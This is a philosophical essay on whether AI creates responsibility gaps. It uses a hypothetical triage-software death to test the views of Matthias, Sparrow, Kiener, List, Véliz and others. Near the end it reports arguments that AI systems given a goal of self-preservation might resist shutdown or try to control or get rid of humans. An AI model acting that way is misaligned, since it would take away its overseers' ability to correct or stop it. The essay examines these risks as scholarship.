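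### Four gaps at the triage desk

So far "responsibility" has mostly meant blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can leave gaps in four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A hospital that names a human reviewer may therefore close one gap and leave the others open. Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. A bureaucracy or a company can also produce them with very simple software, because so many people contribute to each decision.

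People are *culpable* when they are to blame for wrongdoing because of what they intended, knew or controlled. In the triage case, nobody is culpable if everyone has a good excuse. The nurse had forty seconds, the IT staff used the recommended settings, the board relied on the vendor's tests, and the vendor had never seen the software fail on a patient like this one. Naming the nurse as reviewer changes none of these facts, so it wouldn't make it fair to blame her. However, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people can be culpable if they knowingly deploy an unpredictable system, such as a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. If the board knew the triage software was this unpredictable, there may be no culpability gap.

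*Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. One example is a doctor who uses AI to reach a diagnosis and can't tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. Similarly, the triage nurse can tell the family that the screen showed "low priority", but she can't explain why. A reviewer would help if she made her own assessment before looking at the software's, because she would then have her own reasons to give. If she only confirmed the ranking, she could explain only why she trusted it.

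*Public accountability* is the accountability, in Bovens's sense, that public bodies owe, so it applies to the hospital if it is publicly run. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that digital systems move discretion from the officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in welfare systems in some US states. At the hospital, an inspector might ask who decided how much breathlessness should count in an elderly patient's score, and find that only the vendor knows. A named reviewer could attend the hearing but couldn't answer that question. A contract requiring the vendor to disclose how the software works would help much more.

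*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to pursue shared goals and prevent harm. People can fail in it because they don't recognise the duty or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an IT manager who sincerely believes her product benefits the public and that reducing its harmful effects isn't her job. In the triage case, the vendor's engineers might have worked on shortening average waits and left rare, dangerous errors for the hospital to find, while the hospital assumed the vendor had already looked for them. A reviewer could fill part of this gap if her job included searching for patterns of error and she had the training to find them. But appointing her might also widen the gap if the engineers and the board came to see safety as her job.

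Software that talks to patients may add another gap. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, people can't help describing advanced chatbots as making assertions and promises, which normally commit whoever makes them. If a triage chatbot told the patient that a doctor would come within the hour, this would look like a promise, but nobody would have made it. A human reviewer could help directly here, because a nurse with the authority to approve the message would be making the promise on the hospital's behalf.

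### Premises open to attack

The premise most open to objection is that blame for a harm requires control over the particular behaviour that caused it. Writers who hold that people are already responsible reply that knowingly running the risk is enough, and Matthias's remark about selling dangerous lifts partly supports this. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) likewise locate the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology.

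Matthias and Sparrow also consider each candidate separately, and conclude that nobody is responsible because each has an excuse. That doesn't follow if an organisation can be responsible for how it divided the work. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the military chain of command as a whole. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to the older problem of many hands and collective agency. If so, the gap isn't unique to AI, though it may still be real. Da Silva notes that philosophers debate similar gaps for governments and companies.

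Champagne and Tonkens argue in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that responsibility doesn't have to depend on control. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. A medical director could accept this responsibility for the triage software. She would then owe the family an explanation and perhaps her resignation, but it is doubtful that volunteering could make her guilty of an error she had no way to prevent. There is even less reason to blame a junior nurse whom hospital policy names as the responsible person, because the nurse didn't volunteer.

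Sparrow's claim that a machine's autonomy shields its makers from blame can also be disputed. An essay on AIhub argues, much as Chowdhury does about moral outsourcing, that mistaking a system's ability to run without help for moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility. Those who think a machine could answer for itself dispute a different premise, that a machine can never fairly be blamed.

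Matthias's claim that society can't do without learning machines may be true for some tasks, but it needs defending for each one. Nurses ranked patients before there was triage software, so this hospital had an alternative. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that we must either give up the machines or accept the responsibility gap. They propose designing systems and the organisations around them for meaningful human control.

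## The view that people are responsible already

According to the argument for a responsibility gap, it would be unfair to blame anyone for the patient's death, because nobody controlled the ranking that led to it. Many philosophers reply that people are still responsible, though they dispute different steps of the argument. Some hold the hospital responsible for the death, some for the risk it took, and some only for giving the family an explanation.

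### Knowingly taking a risk

A woman who knows she has epilepsy sets off in her car. A few minutes later she has a seizure, can't steer, and seriously injures a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds her responsible because she knew a seizure might cause an accident, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and decided to get in the car. The example challenges Matthias's premise that a person is responsible for a process only if they can control it after it has begun.

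The chapter applies the same reasoning to people who use autonomous machines. A commander can't know when or where an autonomous weapon will go wrong, but the kinds of accident it can cause, such as killing civilians or destroying their homes, are limited and foreseeable. A commander who didn't know this should have. According to Oimann and Tollon, Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander with no control over a particular harm still controls the risk of it. The hospital board is in much the same position. It chose the software, and it knew or should have known that any triage system sometimes ranks an urgent patient too low.

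The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, although he couldn't control what the child did. But arming a child is wrong whatever the child does, so the example doesn't show that someone who was right to use a machine is to blame when the machine makes a mistake.

Defenders of the gap can base their best answer on that difference. A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she overlooks a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The board was reckless if it bought the software after seeing tests in which it missed breathless elderly patients, and negligent if it never asked for the tests. But if the board read the tests, ran a trial and found that the software made fewer dangerous mistakes than the nurses had made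 without it, then it took a reasonable risk, and it is hard to say what it should be blamed for. The driver with epilepsy, by contrast, seems blameworthy largely because she could have taken a bus.

A defender of the chapter can reply that a responsible person is only a candidate for blame or punishment, which may turn out to be undeserved. That makes the claim easier to defend, but it also narrows the disagreement. Matthias could agree that the board has to justify its purchase and still deny that the board is to blame if the justification succeeds.

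It is also unclear whether the board is responsible for the death or only for the risk it took. A second hospital might have bought the same software after the same checks and, by luck, had no patient die. If boards are responsible only for the risk, both are equally responsible. Someone who accepts that result has an answer to Matthias, but it may disappoint a family that wants to blame someone for the death.

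The nurse took a different kind of risk, because she relied on information from the machine. The chapter compares two soldiers who each mean to kill a terror suspect. One shoots the suspect with a pistol, and the other orders a drone to find the suspect by itself and fire. If a manufacturing defect leads the drone to the wrong person, most people would probably consider the second soldier less responsible than the first, though still responsible to some degree. The nurse likewise bears some responsibility for approving a ranking she could have questioned, but less than if she had made the same mistake assessing the patient herself.

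### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Other replies question whether control settles the matter. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson published "Freedom and Resentment", which changed the way many philosophers think about blame. Strawson argued that being responsible depends on practices such as resentment, in which people hold one another responsible. Before then, philosophers had commonly assumed instead that certain capacities, such as the ability to do otherwise, make a person responsible, and that others may hold her responsible only if she has them.

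Oimann and Tollon use this distinction to sort seven participants in the debate about responsibility gaps. Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from capacities, though Sparrow believes in gaps and Himmelreich doesn't. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and deny that AI creates a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in gaps, which suggests that part of the dispute is about responsibility in general and has little to do with machines.

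Tigard argues that people hold one another responsible in many ways and adapt these to new circumstances, so there is no single responsibility gap for AI to create. After the death, the family doesn't need a theory of who controlled a neural network to ask the nurse what she saw, demand the board's reasons for buying the software, or resent the vendor if it shows no concern.

The obvious objection is that a whole society can be wrong about whom to hold responsible. Very young children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Followers of Strawson usually answer that a response must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why anger at a nurse with forty seconds per patient would be unfitting without mentioning how little control she had. Tigard makes a good case that the family may question everyone involved, but the reply is less helpful for deciding whom to blame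 once they have heard the answers.

### Harm that people do unintentionally

Another reply is that the machine's behaviour does not come between people and the harm. People do many things without meaning to. When John pressed the wall button and Mary fell from the treadmill, he broke her arm, although he may only have meant to press a button. Similarly, the board meant to shorten the queue, but by putting the software in charge of it, they also made a sick patient wait too long. On this view, the board and the vendor ranked the patient wrongly without meaning to, so the death is traceable to them and the software is only the means by which they caused it.

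Sparrow would answer that this can't be right for a machine that makes its own choices. When a hospital hires a competent surgeon and she makes a mistake, the mistake is hers, even though the hospital chose to employ her. That argument may work for his imagined aircraft, but it is weak for the triage software, because there is no second agent who could be responsible for the mistake.

Matthias has a better answer, which is that people can do harm unintentionally and be blameless. A guest who trips on a loose carpet and breaks a vase has broken it, but whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have seen the carpet. In the hospital case, the reply makes a good case that the board and the vendor brought about the death, and it rules out the excuse that "the software did it". But to blame them, the family would still have to show that they were careless.

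### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls this a typical problem of many hands. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to find out who was responsible for what and to what degree.

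The chapter distinguishes a responsibility gap from a failure to identify who is responsible. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, you may never find out who dropped it, but somebody did. There would be a responsibility gap only if there were nobody responsible to find, however thorough the investigation.

Llorca Albareda thinks the two problems are harder to keep apart. He argues that anyone who believes in the gap must either hold that responsibility belongs to individuals, which makes the apparent gap a case of many hands, or accept that groups can be responsible as groups. Which description applies depends on how one understands the agency of AI, but in neither case do machines create a new kind of problem.

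Under the first description, investigators at the hospital would look for small failures. Perhaps an engineer noticed odd results for elderly patients and didn't report them, an IT technician left a warning switched off, and a manager cut the night shift by one nurse. Each of them would be responsible for a share of the death. The second description fits if everyone did their job properly, but the hospital had divided the work so that nobody checked how the software treated elderly patients. The hospital would then be responsible for the death, or at least for the arrangement that allowed it. Whether a group can be morally responsible is disputed.

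Defenders of the gap can object that the first description assumes there is some blame to divide. If the investigators find that everyone was careful, there is none, however many people were involved. Defenders can also imagine a case involving only one person. A country doctor writes her own triage program, tests it as well as anyone could, and uses it in her own practice, where one day it makes a mistake she couldn't have predicted. There is no group to hold responsible and it is clear who did what, yet Matthias's question about control remains. The number of people involved probably explains much of the difficulty of assigning responsibility in hospitals, armies and large companies, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

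### Owing an answer without being at fault

Most of the replies so far face the same problem, which is that the people involved may have done nothing wrong. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues that they can still be responsible. He thinks AI usually leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few.

His central example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. He isn't to blame, but under strict moral answerability he still owes the child's parents his reasons for acting as he did. In Kiener's account, two things together are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

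1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had a duty beforehand to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets both conditions, since everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. He can answer briefly, perhaps by saying that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. His answer differs from a bystander's report because he gives his own reasons and assures the parents that he took their child's safety seriously. Strict answerability also differs from liability without fault, because a person who is strictly answerable can escape blame by showing that she took care.

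Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver's case is slightly different, because he did everything his duty required. But his precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and they failed, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for him.

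The driver shouldn't just call the accident bad luck and drive on. That would be callous, and it would harm the parents further by treating their child's death as none of his concern. By answering to them, he acknowledges that he now stands in a special relation to them and that they are entitled to make demands of him. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what we expect from such a driver, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

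David Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable for the accident, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver doesn't think there was any reason to hit the child, and he has no cause to decide differently next time. His duty to the parents could also be explained as a duty of compassion, which needs no new kind of responsibility. Kiener's best reply is that the parents have a right to demand an answer from the driver in particular, and compassion doesn't normally give anyone such a right.

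### Too many people to ask

An accident with a self-driving car has many more causes than the lorry driver's accident, so Kiener considers several ways two people might contribute to one. In one case, Carol writes the car's software, which speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and both Carol and Dan are answerable for it.

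If the software and Dan's settings had each been enough to cause the crash, both people would again be answerable, and neither could use the other as an excuse. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in holding that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. But if Dan's settings caused the crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it only if his settings hadn't, then Carol is not answerable, because her system played no part in the crash.

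In the triage case, suppose the vendor's model gave the patient a slightly low score, and a threshold chosen by the IT staff turned that score into "low priority". The vendor and the IT staff both contributed to the death, and both had a duty to guard against missing urgent patients. The same is true of the board that bought the software and the nurse who approved the ranking. All of them are answerable for the death, meaning that they owe the family their reasons. A second nurse who would have approved the same ranking, but was on her break, is not answerable for it.

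The family can't realistically question every engineer, tester, manager and nurse who played a part. But if they or the hospital pick out a few, Kiener says, the choice will be arbitrary and unjust. A hospital makes this mistake if it sends only the nurse to meet the family.

Kiener's account may make the dilemma less severe than he suggests. He says that a person either is or isn't answerable, but that a larger contribution can strengthen her duty to answer and make it appropriate to approach her first. That would give the family a fair reason to start with the board and the vendor. But contributions are hard to measure. Kiener notes that theories of causation differ on whether a person contributes more when her act alone would have been enough to cause the harm or when the harm wouldn't have happened without it. It may be easier to rank people by how much they had a duty to prevent and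 how much they can explain.

Critics can also object that even with an abundance of answers, there may still be nobody to blame, so the original gap remains. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, Kiener would have closed the gap in moral accountability but not the one in culpability. Kiener replies that the absence of something is a gap only if the thing is needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and nobody thinks anything is missing. He doubts that people need blame once they have a fair and workable way of making one another answer, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. He therefore asks defenders of the gap to explain what blame would add.

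They can give at least a partial explanation. A board that could satisfy every family with a sincere account of its good intentions might have little reason to buy safer software. Kiener's scheme therefore needs some way to put pressure on boards, although fines and compulsory changes could do that without blame. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on criminal law's reverse burdens of proof, under which the accused must prove something that the prosecution would normally have to disprove. Under a similar rule, the hospital would have to show that it had taken care, which would help the family, who are in no position to investigate the software themselves.

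Answerability also has trouble with the promises a triage chatbot might seem to make. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that existing arguments against responsibility gaps don't carry over to such commitments. The board can later explain why it installed the chatbot, but that explanation doesn't give the patient the doctor they seemed to have been promised.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

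Before he argued for abundance, Kiener asked whether a person could make herself responsible for a machine's harm simply by declaring that she was. Words can have this kind of power, as when someone promises to help a friend move house and so acquires a duty she didn't have before. David Enoch had made a similar suggestion about the lorry driver, who in his view isn't responsible immediately after the accident but can and should take responsibility for it.

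Kiener doesn't think anyone can take on blame in this way, so he rejects the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens would have a military commander sign. A commander who was at fault is to blame whether or not she signed, and her signature can't make blame appropriate if she wasn't, just as people can't make themselves hateful by announcing that they deserve hatred. He thinks she can take on the duty to answer, though. He argues that victims have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in receiving one, because they can then insist on it or release the other person from it. Only someone involved in developing or using the system can satisfy that interest, and a stranger who claimed responsibility for the patient's death would only insult the family.

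The strongest objection to the declaration is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that it doesn't have to create any. If many people are already answerable, one of them can permit the others to direct their questions to her. The declaration then offers a way out of his dilemma, because the family has someone to ask and doesn't treat her unjustly by asking, since she volunteered.

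The hospital's medical director would be a good person to take on this duty. She helped decide how the hospital used the software, and she can order an inquiry and report what it finds. Kiener allows that an institution could make taking on the duty a condition of holding certain posts. That is reasonable for a director, but much less so for a triage nurse who needs the job and can hardly refuse.

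### Whether a gap would matter

Even if all these replies fail and nobody is to blame for some deaths, that isn't necessarily a serious problem. Kiener remarks that few writers explain why a gap would be one, and that Peter Königs and Danaher have questioned whether it is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can often achieve two of the purposes of blame and punishment by other means.

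One purpose is prevention. If a recruitment algorithm ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished. Similarly, the vendor's engineers could retrain the triage software to recognise patients like the one who died. But these corrections depend on the engineers looking for the fault and the company paying them to do so, and the prospect of blame gives the company one reason to pay them.

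The other purpose is to affirm the victim's worth. Punishment publicly marks what happened to the victim as wrong, but the chapter points out that a funeral also affirms the value of the person who died. The comparison only partly works, because a funeral shows that the patient mattered but not that the hospital wronged the patient. It would be just as fitting if the patient had died of old age. The chapter's point stands if there was no wrong to mark, but if there was, a ceremony is no substitute for saying so. In any case, the chapter concludes only that prevention and respect are not enough to make a gap a moral tragedy, and it doesn't call blame meaningless.

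In later work, Danaher goes further and suggests that less blame could be an improvement. The Irish Times (2023) reports his concern that holding people responsible can turn into an unhealthy fixation on blame and punishment, and its columnist adds the example of the role of shame in Irish society. A hospital might share this concern because a nurse who expects to be blamed for every bad ranking may stop reporting the ones she notices. But the hospital would still have good reason to want her explanation, so Danaher's point supports blaming people less but gives little support for asking them fewer questions.

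### Changing the concept

If the ordinary concept of responsibility leaves gaps, philosophers could also change the concept. *Engineering Responsibility in the Age of AI* compares revising the concept so that the gaps disappear with keeping it because revision carries its own risks. It argues that keeping the concept is a promising strategy that philosophers have neglected.

The triage case shows one such risk. If the hospital defined the responsible person as whoever approved the ranking, someone would count as responsible for every death, but the change would hide the problem that the old definition exposed. Kiener's proposal is more careful, because it adds a duty to answer without changing the conditions for blame. He says we already recognise that duty in the lorry driver's case, though Shoemaker could fairly call it a revision.

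Some writers doubt that the concept of responsibility is worth so much effort. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, thinks that the existing system of moral responsibility is flawed and that attempts to rescue it from AI are misguided. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that talk of responsibility obscures the complexity of moral situations, and recommends a more varied moral vocabulary. An inquiry could follow that advice and report, without using the word "responsible", that the vendor's model contributed to the death, the board took a reasonable risk, the IT staff were careless about one threshold, and all of them owe the family an explanation. But the family would still have to decide whether to forgive the IT staff.

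## The view that a machine could answer for itself

The writers who reply to Matthias look for the people or organisations that should answer for the patient's death. A smaller group of writers thinks a machine could one day answer for its own decisions, and some of them think it could do so without being conscious.

Whether inner states matter depends on the kind of responsibility. They make no difference to causal responsibility, because the software contributed to the death whether or not it felt anything. They also matter little to liability, because a court that orders compensation needs a defendant with money or insurance, and a legislature could let a machine have both.

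Role responsibility is less clear. The hospital gave the software the job of putting patients in order, and engineers can say it did the job badly. But that job is closer to the function of a smoke alarm than to the duty of a nurse, who can understand her duty, neglect it or object to it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding a duty requires consciousness.

For accountability in Bovens's sense, the software's inner states may matter for sanctions, since the software might have to mind a sanction for it to count as one. The main dispute is about moral responsibility, because people who blame someone usually assume that she understood what she was doing and could care about it.

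### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible. They give three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change its state without one, and adaptive if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A nurse who sees only arrivals and rankings may notice that the triage software treats similar patients differently from one month to the next, and consider it adaptive. An engineer who can see the learning procedure may find that the procedure itself never changes, and conclude that the software follows fixed rules. Software that stopped learning before the vendor sold it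 isn't adaptive at either level, so on this account it isn't an agent.

On this view, an agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold that the observer sets, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that nobody with a treatable emergency waits more than half an hour. The triage software violated it on the night the patient died, so it is evil in this sense, even if it ranked ten thousand other patients correctly. Most experienced nurses would probably count as evil too, because one violation is enough.

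This kind of verdict can't amount to blame, and Floridi and Sanders don't intend it to. They call an agent accountable for an outcome if it is the source of it, but they think responsibility also requires the right intentions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that accountability can't be separated from responsibility, because being a moral agent just is being responsible for one's moral actions. The disagreement is partly about words. The family couldn't use Floridi and Sanders's verdict to decide whom to blame, although it could help the hospital decide what to switch off.

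*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes another proposal, Mark Coeckelbergh's theory of virtual moral agency, in which moral agency depends mainly on how people perceive the machine. On this theory, a robot can matter morally without having any mental states. If perception also determined who was responsible, a vendor could shift blame onto its software by giving it a name and a voice that sounds worried.

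### What machines and companies have in common

Dignum compares machines with companies to show that legal status doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List uses the same comparison to argue that a machine could be morally responsible.

List starts with agency. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by attributing beliefs and goals to them. He argues that if the best explanation must include those beliefs and goals, there is a provisional reason to think the firm or state really has them. He thinks some AI systems are agents in the same sense.

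An agent of this kind need not be responsible for anything. A cat has goals, but nobody holds it responsible for killing a bird. List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

1. It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
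3. It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

Consciousness is not one of these conditions. A well-organised company can meet them with the help of a compliance department or an ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge what it does by giving it reasons, and it can give reasons back. Philip Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable".

The triage software fails the first condition because it scores patients without being able to consider whether it would be wrong to leave a breathless old man in a corridor. List wrote before chatbots that discuss moral questions at length were in common use, and a newer triage chatbot might explain very well why such a patient should go first. To meet his condition, its rankings would also have to follow from that judgement. If it explained the ethics of triage well but ranked the patient last because of a pattern in old records, the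 explanation would do little to meet the condition.

One objection is that people design, own and operate every machine, so they must bear its responsibility. Like Sparrow, List replies that a machine's makers resemble the parents of an adult child. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. This includes the nurse, the board and the vendor. But their combined responsibility may be less than a person would have had for the same act, and only a responsible machine could bear the rest.

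As List recognises, it doesn't follow that the machine is responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but the hurricane isn't responsible either. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reach a similar result by distinguishing moral agents from minimal agents, which can reason and act but can't respond to moral considerations. People can blame a machine that is a moral agent, so no gap remains, but they can't blame one that is only a minimal agent, as machines are usually assumed to be.

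Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't think responsibility gaps exist. When nobody seems to be to blame, they argue, either the harm was an accident or someone could have prevented it earlier and is indirectly to blame. They still count moral agency as one way to make artificial agents less dangerous. On their account, a hospital might want software that responds to moral considerations because it would harm fewer patients, even if nobody needed to blame it.

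List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because building them is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. The triage case supports the objection, since the hospital needs software that ranks patients correctly, and a trial on past patients would test that better than a test of moral reasoning.

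The comment also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. A contract could oblige the vendor to compensate the family, but it couldn't make a careful vendor guilty. So until someone builds a moral machine, List's rule would mainly ensure that there is a defendant who has to pay compensation.

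### Sharing the duty to prevent harm

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, agrees that people can't fairly blame today's AI systems because, according to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, the systems lack consciousness and intention, don't fully control their behaviour, and often can't explain it. He still thinks people and machines can share responsibility for preventing and correcting harm. In his view, developers and users have a duty to monitor AI systems, modify them, and disconnect or delete them if necessary, and an AI system that is autonomous enough has the same duty.

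Noh draws on Floridi's work about responsibility without fault. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi considers networks whose agents include humans, programs and hybrids of the two. The triage desk is a small network of this kind, since the software produces the ranking and the nurse puts it into effect.

At the hospital, the software's share of the duty might be to flag patients unlike any in its training data, and to stop ranking if its error rate rose too high. These features would be useful, but calling them duties adds little unless somebody can hold the software to them, and if it fails to perform them, the vendor's engineers will have to fix it. Noh's proposal is a reasonable way to divide the work of preventing another death, but it gives the family no reason to question the software about this one.

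### Punishing a machine

Sparrow argues that machines can't be held responsible because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. List's comparison of machines with companies suggests a reply. A company can't suffer either, but a court can take its assets or withdraw its permission to operate, and could do the same to a machine that owned something.

That reply is weaker for machines than for companies. List himself notes that people make up a company, whereas they only design a machine and put it into operation. Bryson's objection to treating machines like companies therefore applies here too, because the triage software contains no people whom a fine could affect.

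Véliz thinks machines aren't moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts a thought experiment about zombies, which in philosophy are exact physical copies of people that behave the same way but have no experiences. A moral zombie could give money to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no empathy or guilt. She argues that it couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

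Véliz argues that a being must feel to value anything, and must value things to act for moral reasons. Someone who has been in pain knows what it would mean to hurt another person, and this knowledge can move her to hold back. A robot might offer to carry a shopper's bags whenever it detected that the shopper was struggling. In Véliz's view, the robot would be following an instruction rather than acting for a reason, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. For a system that feels nothing, she says, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The triage software weighs chest pain in much this way.

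Véliz doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. A critic could say that people learn about most kinds of suffering from others' descriptions, and that a machine might learn about all of them that way. Véliz can answer that the descriptions mean something only to a listener with some experience of her own. That seems plausible, but nobody could test it by watching what the machine does, since a moral zombie by definition behaves exactly like a person.

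Some of Véliz's observations about behaviour are also out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it. Chatbot users now often change what a system does by arguing with it. She can reply that the argument is just another input to the chatbot, but then her case depends entirely on sentience, and the chatbot's behaviour is no longer evidence for either side.

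Véliz also has a practical argument, which would apply even if robots were sentient. She says that punishing a robot, for example by locking it in a cell, would be "mere staging". Meanwhile, the people who designed, bought and ran it would escape blame and have less reason to be careful next time. This is a good reason not to blame machines instead of people, but a weaker reason against blaming both.

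*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* claims more generally that blame has no point unless it can affect its target. This could mean that blame must be able to change what the target does. If so, machines that learn from penalties may qualify for blame. Or it could mean that blame must be able to make the target feel guilt or shame, which excludes any machine without feelings.

The second reading seems too strict for human beings, though. Historians blame dead tyrants, and a family can blame a surgeon who has died since the operation. A defender can say that the tyrant and the surgeon were at least capable of guilt when they acted. That answer still excludes the triage software because of its inner states.

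### Electronic persons

A legislature could make a machine a legal person without settling any of these questions. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore a legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". (The Guardian letter replying to Dignum dates the resolution to 2016.) List reports that supporters wanted robots to have their own insurance and compared the proposed status to that of companies. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were only trying to escape responsibility for what their machines did.

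Whether Sharkey is right depends on what happens to claims against the people involved. Suppose the triage software were a legal person with £200,000 of insurance, and the family's losses came to £1 million. If the family could claim the rest from the vendor and the hospital, they would lose nothing. If they could sue only the software, the vendor would have limited its own losses by buying an insurance policy.

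List points out that making companies legal persons doesn't absolve their directors of responsibility, and says the same would be true of AI. But the owners of a limited company usually don't have to pay its debts, and a vendor would have good reason to ask for similar protection. A legislature could secure compensation more simply by requiring the vendor to carry enough insurance.

List thinks that whether machines should be granted legal personhood depends on whether it would serve the interests of those who matter for their own sake, chiefly humans. He calls rights justified this way derivative. A university, for example, has a right to make contracts because it needs to employ staff and own buildings in order to teach. He suspects that personhood isn't justified while AI systems have only limited autonomy, but thinks that could change.

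In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems some rights could make people safer. They consider capable systems whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch off such a system or change its goals at will, it has little to lose by turning against them. But if it can own property, make contracts and sue, it may expect to gain more from trade than from conflict.

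This argument can apply to a system that isn't conscious, as long as it pursues goals and responds to incentives. People must also have something to offer that the system couldn't more easily take. The argument doesn't apply to the triage software, which has nothing to bargain for.

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's legislature ruled it out in 2022, along with personhood for animals and parts of the environment, and in 2024 Utah's legislature barred public bodies from granting or recognising it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. A statute can decide who may own property or appear in court, but it can't change whether a system is sentient. Ohio wouldn't need that declaration to deny machines legal status, since a legislature can do so for practical reasons.

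### Switching off a machine that has interests

Even if inner states don't affect who must answer for a machine, they could affect what people may do to it. List thinks that only a being with subjective experience, or at least the potential for it, can matter for its own sake. He considers a conscious machine very hypothetical, but if there were one, people would need a justification for switching it off.

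Bengio fears this would make dangerous systems harder to stop. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* discusses an article in *Science* in which he and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino imagine a society that believes its machines are conscious. People in that society might give the machines the goal of preserving themselves. A sufficiently intelligent machine with that goal would foresee that humans might turn it off, and might try to control them or get rid of them.

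If the machines also had a legal right to survive, people might not be able to shut down an unsafe class of systems without breaking the law. Bengio and Elmoznino compare this problem to nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody thinks the bombs have rights. They recommend building systems that seem and function more like tools. Their argument is about what people believe, so it applies even if no machine is ever conscious.

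The essay argues that although a right to survive could interfere with safety, such rights have limits. People may kill in self-defence only if the threat is serious enough and they have no milder way to stop it. The same principle would apply to a dangerous machine with morally important interests. The hospital board could take the software off the triage desk immediately and keep a copy, which would protect patients without destroying anything. The board would need a much better reason to delete every copy.

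The essay accepts that treating powerful AI agents proportionately might leave less room for error, and gives this as a further reason not to create them. It says that giving them no protection is also risky, because a system whose goals conflict with ours might then be less willing to cooperate, and people might seriously mistreat a being that really was conscious.

If the hospital's software had interests, the board and the vendor would still have to answer for the patient's death, but they would have less freedom to act on their answer. A board that promised the family it would never use the software again might also have to explain what it planned to do with the software.

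### A decision by someone who bears its weight

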